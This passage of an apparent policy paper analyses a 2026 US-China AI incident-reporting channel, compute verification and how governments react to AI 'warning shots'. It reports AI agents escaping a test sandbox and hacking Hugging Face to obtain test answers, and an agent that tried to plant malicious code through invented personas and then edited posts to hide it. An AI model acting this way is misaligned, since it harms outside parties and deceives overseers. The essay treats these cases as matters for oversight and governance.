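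Outsiders had already suggested a hotline. In August 2023 the AI company OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a workshop on how states could reduce the risks AI poses to international stability. The six measures they listed included crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. In September 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents. Governments therefore had proposals to work from, although these were less finished than the drafts for the Moscow-Washington link had been.

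President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted", even though the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had joined the trip at the last minute. Afterwards China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement by the time CSIS wrote. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run from Stanford, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

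China raised the idea of an AI dialogue first. The Americans had usually been the ones to ask for military hotlines, and Chinese officers had left their calls unanswered. Beijing had less reason to see the AI dialogue as a favour to Washington, which makes Chinese officials somewhat more likely to use a channel that comes out of it.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

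The report was wrong. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). American forces were preparing to intercept and board the vessel when officials found the mistake, shortly before the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so the details deserve some caution.

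This kind of error had happened before, without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for about three weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States refused to apologise, and the affair became a lasting grievance in China. A forced boarding in wartime would probably have caused a worse quarrel, especially if someone had been hurt.

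An incident channel would probably not have prevented it. American officers believed the report, so they did not know there was an accident to announce. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but would have had little reason to trust the answer, and the question might have alerted the crew. The channel would have been more useful after a boarding, when Washington needed to explain quickly that it had acted on a mistake. Even then, officials would have had to decide whether an analyst's misuse of a chatbot counted as an AI incident or an ordinary intelligence failure.

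Like other near misses, the episode may have reassured the officials who knew about it, because someone caught the error in time. The public did not learn of it until CNN's report, so for several months it could not create pressure for an agreement.

### The September agreement

On Sunday 20 September, two days after CNN's report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for the eighth round of their trade talks. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* by the state broadcaster 央视新闻. The officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

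Bessent told CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. Bessent hoped that the two sides would start to discuss protocols and reach a common view of the main risks, such as runaway agents (AI systems that act on their own and escape control) and non-state groups, including those active in cyberspace. Bessent added that AI companies were responsible for what their agents did and could slow down their research at any time, but he did not offer to make them slow down.

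The leaders' agreement followed at the end of the week. The White House published the American text on the evening of 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own the next day. Each text has three sentences on AI. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

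| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the usual term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. The two governments presumably mean the same thing, but an official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing alert could read the American wording literally and not report an accident with a less capable system.

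At the summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese statement light on details and found no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the news agency that the emphasis on regular contact between officials suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders. That is a reasonable hope, though Trump and Xi's personal warmth also made the agreement easy to announce.

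### From Washington to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent spoke of the channel as still being set up, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He said the wider dialogue was meant to protect against shared risks and against "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command.

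Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the United States had announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. In September he had told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

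It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place. Officials may have counted the leaders' conversation, or a discussion between their aides in Shenzhen, as the next exchange. No decision from a separate session has become public. The trade talks are better documented. On 19 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that agriculture was easier to advance than AI or chips and that both sides might want to begin with something easy.

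Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Whether they will discuss AI there is uncertain.

The two governments kept chip controls out of the AI agreement, and neither promised to slow its own development. These omissions probably made the agreement possible, because China wants the chips, the United States wants to stay ahead, and a channel for alerts threatens neither aim. The September agreement also lets both governments keep developing AI as fast as they can.

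### What nobody has defined

The Moscow-Washington hotline went into service 71 days after the superpowers signed an agreement to create it. By 5 December 2026, the same number of days after the White House announced the AI channel, neither government appeared to have declared it open. The delay may not matter much, since rivals can install a secure line quickly once they know what it is for.

The harder task is settling what the channel is for. Public statements do not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. The convention that followed Chernobyl settled far more, though it is vague in places.

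| | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Parallel announcements |
| Trigger | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | A "serious" incident, not publicly defined |
| Who judges seriousness | At first, the state where the accident happened | Not public |
| Speed | "Forthwith" | Promptly, according to Bessent |
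| Contents of a warning | A list of facts, such as time, place and likely cause | Not public |
| Who answers | An office on duty at all hours | Not public |

Officials may have settled some of these points in private. But in September Bessent hoped only to start discussing protocols, so it seems more likely that the points remain open.

The most important gap in the table is probably who judges how serious an incident is, because the country that has had an accident and the country that might suffer from it want different thresholds. Suppose an American company loses control of an agent that might reach Chinese computers. Admitting this would do Washington 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and what it revealed about the system. If the agent reached China without warning, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, which would do Washington 20 units of harm. Washington does best to send an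 alert only if it thinks the chance of that mistake is above 10 percent (2 ÷ 20).

Suppose that Beijing would lose 100 from an unexpected intrusion and 1 from checking a false alarm. It would want a warning whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeded 1 percent. At 5 percent, Washington would stay silent even though Beijing would very much want to know. The numbers are invented, but governments in both positions have these motives, and the roles would be reversed if the accident were Chinese. A fixed trigger, such as any loss of control over an agent with internet access, would take the decision away from the side that prefers silence. It would also produce many more alerts, and officials who receive dozens of trivial ones may stop reading them carefully.

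A government can warn its rival only about what it knows. Private companies build the leading American models, so the speed of an American alert depends partly on how soon a company tells Washington. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives at imminent risk. An AI agent attacking computers abroad could finish in an afternoon, before either deadline. The reports also go to state or local authorities, not to the Treasury. In China the state has more power over companies, but as Chernobyl showed, local managers and party officials in a one-party state can have strong reasons to delay bad news.

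The most valuable message on such a channel might be that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and not from the government, but a government that had launched the attack on purpose would send the same message. To be believed, the sender might have to hand over records of what the agent did, which could expose a company's methods or a weakness in its defences. A denial is more credible if it arrives before the other side has noticed the attack, and this is the best argument for setting a low threshold.

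It is also unclear which officials would run the channel. Diplomats and national security staff led the American side in Geneva in 2024, but the Treasury led in New York. The trade negotiators meet often and know one another, but they do not command cyber forces or inspect AI companies. Their work also depends on a trade truce that, as of November, was due to expire on 10 January 2027. China suspended several channels with the United States in 2022 over Taiwan. If the AI channel is part of the trade relationship, a tariff dispute could close it, leaving the two countries without it if an AI accident followed.

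### Did the near miss cause the channel?

CNN's report probably did not prompt the emergency line. Bessent and He agreed on the line on a Sunday, two days after the report was published, but two governments could hardly have devised and agreed on a channel over a weekend, and China had announced an AI dialogue four months earlier.

The date of CNN's report may be the wrong one to look at, because some American officials had known about the ship since the spring. The question is why Washington, which issued no statement about an AI dialogue after the May summit, agreed in September to a dialogue that included a channel. If the near miss happened before the summit, American silence afterwards suggests that it made little impression. If it happened later, it might have helped to change minds in Washington. The near miss cannot explain the Chinese announcement in May unless Beijing knew about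 it, and there is no sign that Beijing did.

Neither government publicly linked the ship to the channel. Their silence is weak evidence that the two were unrelated, since the Americans did not want to publicize an embarrassing mistake and China might not have wanted to spoil a state visit. Bessent's explanation is better evidence. He worried about runaway agents and non-state groups, and the one case he discussed was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An analyst who trusts a chatbot too much is a different problem, and a channel run by economic officials would be an odd way to address it.

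Other explanations fit at least as well. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks before the summit. Trump and Xi also needed results to announce from a visit that settled none of their main disputes, and a channel required little of either side. The two governments would very likely have announced it that week even if no analyst had asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo.

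If the near miss influenced anything in September, it more plausibly influenced the promised memorandum on military crisis communications, because the memorandum covers the forces that would have boarded the ship. But the two militaries had been arguing about how to reach each other in a crisis since at least 2001, so that agreement can also be explained without the chatbot's mistake.

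## Could an AI incident meet the conditions?

The United States and China agreed on their incident channel without a crisis, and it required little of them. Many people who want stronger agreements expect them to follow a *warning shot*, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a larger future danger but short of a global catastrophe. In the earlier cases, rivals reached agreement when both felt at least some danger and the first step required fairly little of them. A series of AI incidents in July 2026 gives a first indication of how governments might react.

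### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CNAS, describes what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The models found unknown software flaws and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test and broke in to get them, although nobody had told them to attack anyone.

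OpenAI apparently did not know about the escape until Hugging Face described the attack, roughly a week after it happened. As at Forsmark in 1986, the people affected raised the alarm. But Soviet officials already knew about their accident and had kept quiet.

More disclosures followed. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company's models had also compromised accounts on other platforms. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents from its own security tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

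The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had discovered a case of its own two days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

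Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. In October, AISI reported that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

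### Who responded

The companies and testers responded first. OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*) and promised a review with outside advisers. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published independent assessments. But the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter that OpenAI had still not released its logs. AISI warned the code-sharing site GitHub, helped to remove what the agents had left there and began adding live monitoring to its tests.

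A White House official said that President Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). On the same day, 23 July, two members of the House proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped control. Another group proposed compulsory security audits. Other proposals predated the incident. Senator Mark Warner had suggested that the National Security Agency test powerful models before release, and a bill to require reports of AI incidents dated from 25 June.

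Congress therefore had several ready-made proposals but passed none of them. In September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana said that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By then, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slowdown. Warner's explanation was that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", so he evidently did not think the events of July had been one.

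LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that senators from both parties were working on a bill at the time, mainly because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. An insider's warning seems to have influenced them more than an actual break-in did.

By early December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them is law. The White House, through a body called the SI Force, has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from what happened in July, since Coxon's resignation and an election came in between.

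The international response was much weaker. Bessent mentioned the Hugging Face attack when he explained the incident channel, so the attack may have contributed a little to the agreement on that channel. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The July incidents have not led governments to agree on any new limits on AI.

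### A military misjudgement

A worse incident might do more to make rivals cooperate. Suppose an American AI system that combines radar and satellite data mistakes a Chinese exercise near Taiwan for the start of an attack, and an American destroyer opens fire. Sailors die on both sides, and the two presidents stop the fighting after a day.

Both countries would have come close to war, as in 1962. But they would see a shared danger only if their leaders blamed the software rather than each other. Beijing might well conclude that the United States had attacked and was using the software as an excuse. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, each side blamed the other, and they signed no new agreements for years.

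The cause would be hard to prove because the evidence would be in American military computers. To convince Beijing, the US Navy would have to reveal how it detects threats. People could also easily blame the officer who trusted the system, just as they could blame the analyst whose use of a chatbot almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

Researchers have some evidence that AI advice can make a crisis worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. The experiment used simulations and models that are now old, so it would not show what had gone wrong on a particular ship.

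The most likely agreement would be a better military crisis line, since the two countries have already promised a memorandum on one. They might also extend their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to other weapons. That would also involve little sacrifice, but compliance would be almost impossible to check. An inspector who watched an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had weighed the computer's advice or just accepted it.

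### An agent that damages infrastructure

Suppose instead that an agent escapes from a company's test, as OpenAI's models did, and copies itself onto rented servers. For a week it disables the software that runs ports and power stations in the United States, China and a dozen other countries, and patients die in hospitals without electricity.

This incident comes closest to meeting the conditions. It harms both rivals, and neither government intended it. Investigators could probably work out the cause from the company's logs, although Chinese officials would want to see those logs themselves. If the agent had hit China first, or much harder than the United States, those officials would suspect an American weapon.

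The two governments could also adopt a mutual duty to warn modelled on the 1986 convention, share the technical signs that defenders use to recognise the agent, and require companies to keep dangerous tests off the internet. None of these steps would slow development much. Each country could check part of the agreement for itself, because it would notice damage that the other had failed to report.

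The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a reason for doubt, since it also hit many countries at once and led to little international cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues put its cost at around $8 billion. They also note that a researcher stopped it by buying a domain name, and that Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack. Because it was so easy to stop, the attack can look like a failure to keep software updated.

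They conclude that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption, but also that crises which hurt all major powers equally offer the best prospects for comprehensive rules. These lessons are difficult to combine. Perhaps narrow crises produce quick repairs and broad ones produce rules, in which case the agent would have to do a great deal of damage before governments did more than fix the software.

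### A pathogen made with the help of AI

In the third case, a small group uses AI to engineer a virus that kills several million people worldwide. Every government would feel endangered, but that was also true during COVID-19.

The cause would be harder to establish than in either of the other cases. Scientists would have to show that someone had made the virus and that AI had made an important difference. They still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. If the group had used several accounts with different companies, no company would have a full record. If it had downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, there might be no record at all. If the model came from a rival country, saying so could start a quarrel like the one over Wuhan.

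The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans such weapons, but it has no inspectors, and talks on stronger checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Pandemic Agreement is not in force. Governments could fairly cheaply require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and inspectors could check this by placing suspicious test orders, but an agreement to do so would regulate DNA sales rather than AI. Governments might even decide they needed more powerful AI to design vaccines faster.

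| | Military misjudgement | Agent damages infrastructure | Pathogen made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides feel endangered | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Cause is clear | No | Partly | No |
| Proposal is ready | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Can check without exposing secrets | Phone line yes, human control no | Partly | DNA screening yes, AI models no |
| First step is cheap | Yes | Yes | Partly |
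| Likely first agreement | A better crisis line | A duty to warn | DNA screening |

These scores are guesses about events that have not happened, and small changes to the scenarios would change the scores. But none of the likely first agreements would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

### Why limits on AI are harder to check

Open-air nuclear tests and secret CFC production left traces in air that other countries could sample. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does any large data centre. A satellite image can show the building, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

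Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, used a sensor to identify banned missiles by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for finding out what an AI model might do. Researchers are trying to work out how models function internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

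Governments could instead limit the computing power used for training, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a forbidden run of that length needs about 29,000 chips. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two thirds each year, then after two years about 3,200 chips could match that run in 100 days.

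The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on computing, as the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone cuts became easier as substitutes got cheaper, but a lower limit on computing would cover more companies and smaller buildings, so compliance would get harder to check each year.

AI disarmament is also hard to prove. Inspectors can watch a government cut up a missile, but a government that deletes a model cannot prove that it kept no copy.

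Some researchers are more hopeful. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once. But nobody has yet built much of the equipment or tested it against a determined government.

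The equipment would also have to avoid a problem Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control, where checks good enough to catch cheating may reveal too much. A device might confirm how much computing a company had used without copying its model, much as the neutron detector identified a missile without revealing its design. China and the United States would both have to trust that the device did nothing else.

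Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may change while diplomats negotiate. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and recommend building confidence through openness instead of setting limits. That seems right for now, because a duty to warn needs much less checking than a limit on training, although hidden accidents would remain a problem.

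### Incident reports that stop at the border

Some governments already require AI companies to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires this of developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

| | Early Notification Convention | EU rules for the most capable models | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state | The developer | The developer |
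| Who receives the report | States that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State or local authorities |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Applies before any harm occurs | Yes, if a release is likely | Mostly not | In some cases |

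Under the EU and California rules, companies report to their regulators, but nothing requires those regulators to tell a rival government. Beijing could learn about an escaped agent from the news even if the EU rules worked as intended. The rules also mostly concern incidents that have caused serious harm, so they may not cover near misses, which governments could learn from with the least harm.

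The deadlines also run from when a company learns of an incident. In July late detection was the larger problem, because the behaviour that AISI discovered on 28 July had begun three days earlier, and OpenAI's models escaped about a week before the company seems to have realised. Shorter deadlines like China's would not have removed those delays, although they would speed up reporting once an incident is detected. China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

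The US federal government still depends largely on what companies choose to disclose. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems. One OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. The bill of 25 June would require developers to report significant risks and incidents. Such a law may be the most useful preparation for an international duty to warn, because the government can only warn other countries about incidents it knows of.

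### Would governments heed a warning shot?

People who expect a warning shot to move governments can point to how quickly American politics changed in 2026. The July incidents caused limited damage and no known injuries, yet by December members of Congress had gone from proposing a kill switch to proposing that developers get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis speeds up decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. An incident that killed people would probably do more of both.

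Others expect governments to explain incidents away, and the details from July would make that easy. AISI had left internet access on and the filters off, OpenAI's security had serious flaws, and a human caught the malicious code. Governments could cite each of these facts to argue for a less drastic remedy than limiting AI. People may also get used to incidents that gradually get worse. An attack by an AI system even gives governments a reason to buy more AI for their defence.

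A third group expects a faster race. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned on 9 September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Trump also cited the American lead as his reason for being reluctant to add guardrails. An accident may even strengthen the motive to race by showing how capable the rival's systems are. OpenAI's models found unknown flaws and used them to break into another company. A Chinese general who read about that might worry less about runaway AI than about what the American armed forces could do with such a model.

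In an assurance game, fear of a shared danger makes restraint easier, while fear of the rival makes it harder. A single AI incident could cause both fears, and the country behind in AI is probably more likely to fear the rival.

The three expectations are compatible. Eleven days after his warning about China, Bessent agreed on an emergency line with He Lifeng. After a serious incident, the most likely outcome is stricter rules at home and a modest agreement abroad, while both countries keep racing. So far the sceptics have been mostly right about international agreements but too pessimistic about domestic politics.

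An incident large enough to change this might also be too large to recover from. Nobody can control how large an incident will be, so the case for limits on AI should not depend on one.

### Treaties prepared in advance

The Chatham House paper recommends preparing for a crisis now. Governments would draft "off-the-shelf" agreements with fixed core obligations and separate parts that they could adapt to the type of crisis. They would also agree on red lines and the particular procedures that crossing them would trigger. Other proposals include private channels between officials, regular contact between technical experts, emergency powers for governments and joint investigations to establish the cause of an incident.

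History supports much of this, because a draft or an earlier proposal helped governments to agree quickly after Cuba and Chernobyl. But several of the proposals have weaknesses:

- A draft does not supply the will to sign it. Switzerland had a text ready for the Convention on Nuclear Safety after Fukushima, and other governments rejected it.
- To write the drafts, governments would already have to agree on the main obligations, which the United States and China have not managed to do. Drafts written only by American allies could look to Beijing like a rival's plan.
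- The paper suggests leaving enforcement and the sharing of costs until later. Governments did something similar with the Pandemic Agreement, and the postponed annex has kept it from taking effect.
- If governments can choose among separate parts, they will probably choose the cheapest. That would still be better than nothing, but it would not produce the comprehensive rules that the paper hopes for.
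- The paper would base crisis teams on allied countries and on the network of AI safety institutes. Allies can investigate quickly because they already share intelligence, but their findings might not convince China. An AI accident between rivals needs investigators whom both accept.

The institutes would also need more money. CNAS puts the American institute's annual budget at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the British one, and cites recommendations of $59 million to $100 million. An institute with $10 million a year would struggle to reconstruct an attack by a system that cost far more to build.

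The most useful draft would probably be short. It could define which incidents require a warning, list the facts to send and let experts from both countries examine the same logs under agreed restrictions. Kelly and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Joint exercises would help build that habit, and officials would learn which parts of the draft did not work.

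### Signs to watch for

After a serious incident, the following signs would help to show which way the two governments were heading.

| | Towards an agreement | Explaining it away | Towards a faster race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | The responsible government warns its rival before the press reports the incident | The company handles it alone | Each government accuses the other |
| Investigation | Experts from both countries see the same logs | The company reviews itself and repairs its test set-up | The government classifies the evidence |
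| What officials talk about | How to prevent a similar accident anywhere | One company's mistakes | Who is ahead |
| Following months | A defined trigger for warnings and joint exercises | No new duties | More money for military AI and exemptions from safety rules |

Tighter American limits on chip exports would be weak evidence of a faster race, because the United States was already tightening them in November 2026. Another announcement of talks would also be weak evidence of cooperation. A concession that either government had refused to make before the incident would be much stronger evidence, for example if China let outside experts examine a model or the United States agreed to report accidents with unreleased models.

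Testing a crisis hotline is one sign of readiness that can be observed without an accident. American and Soviet operators began testing their new hotline every hour in 1963. If Washington and Beijing still have not exchanged a test message by mid-2027, they are unlikely to have a working channel when they need one.
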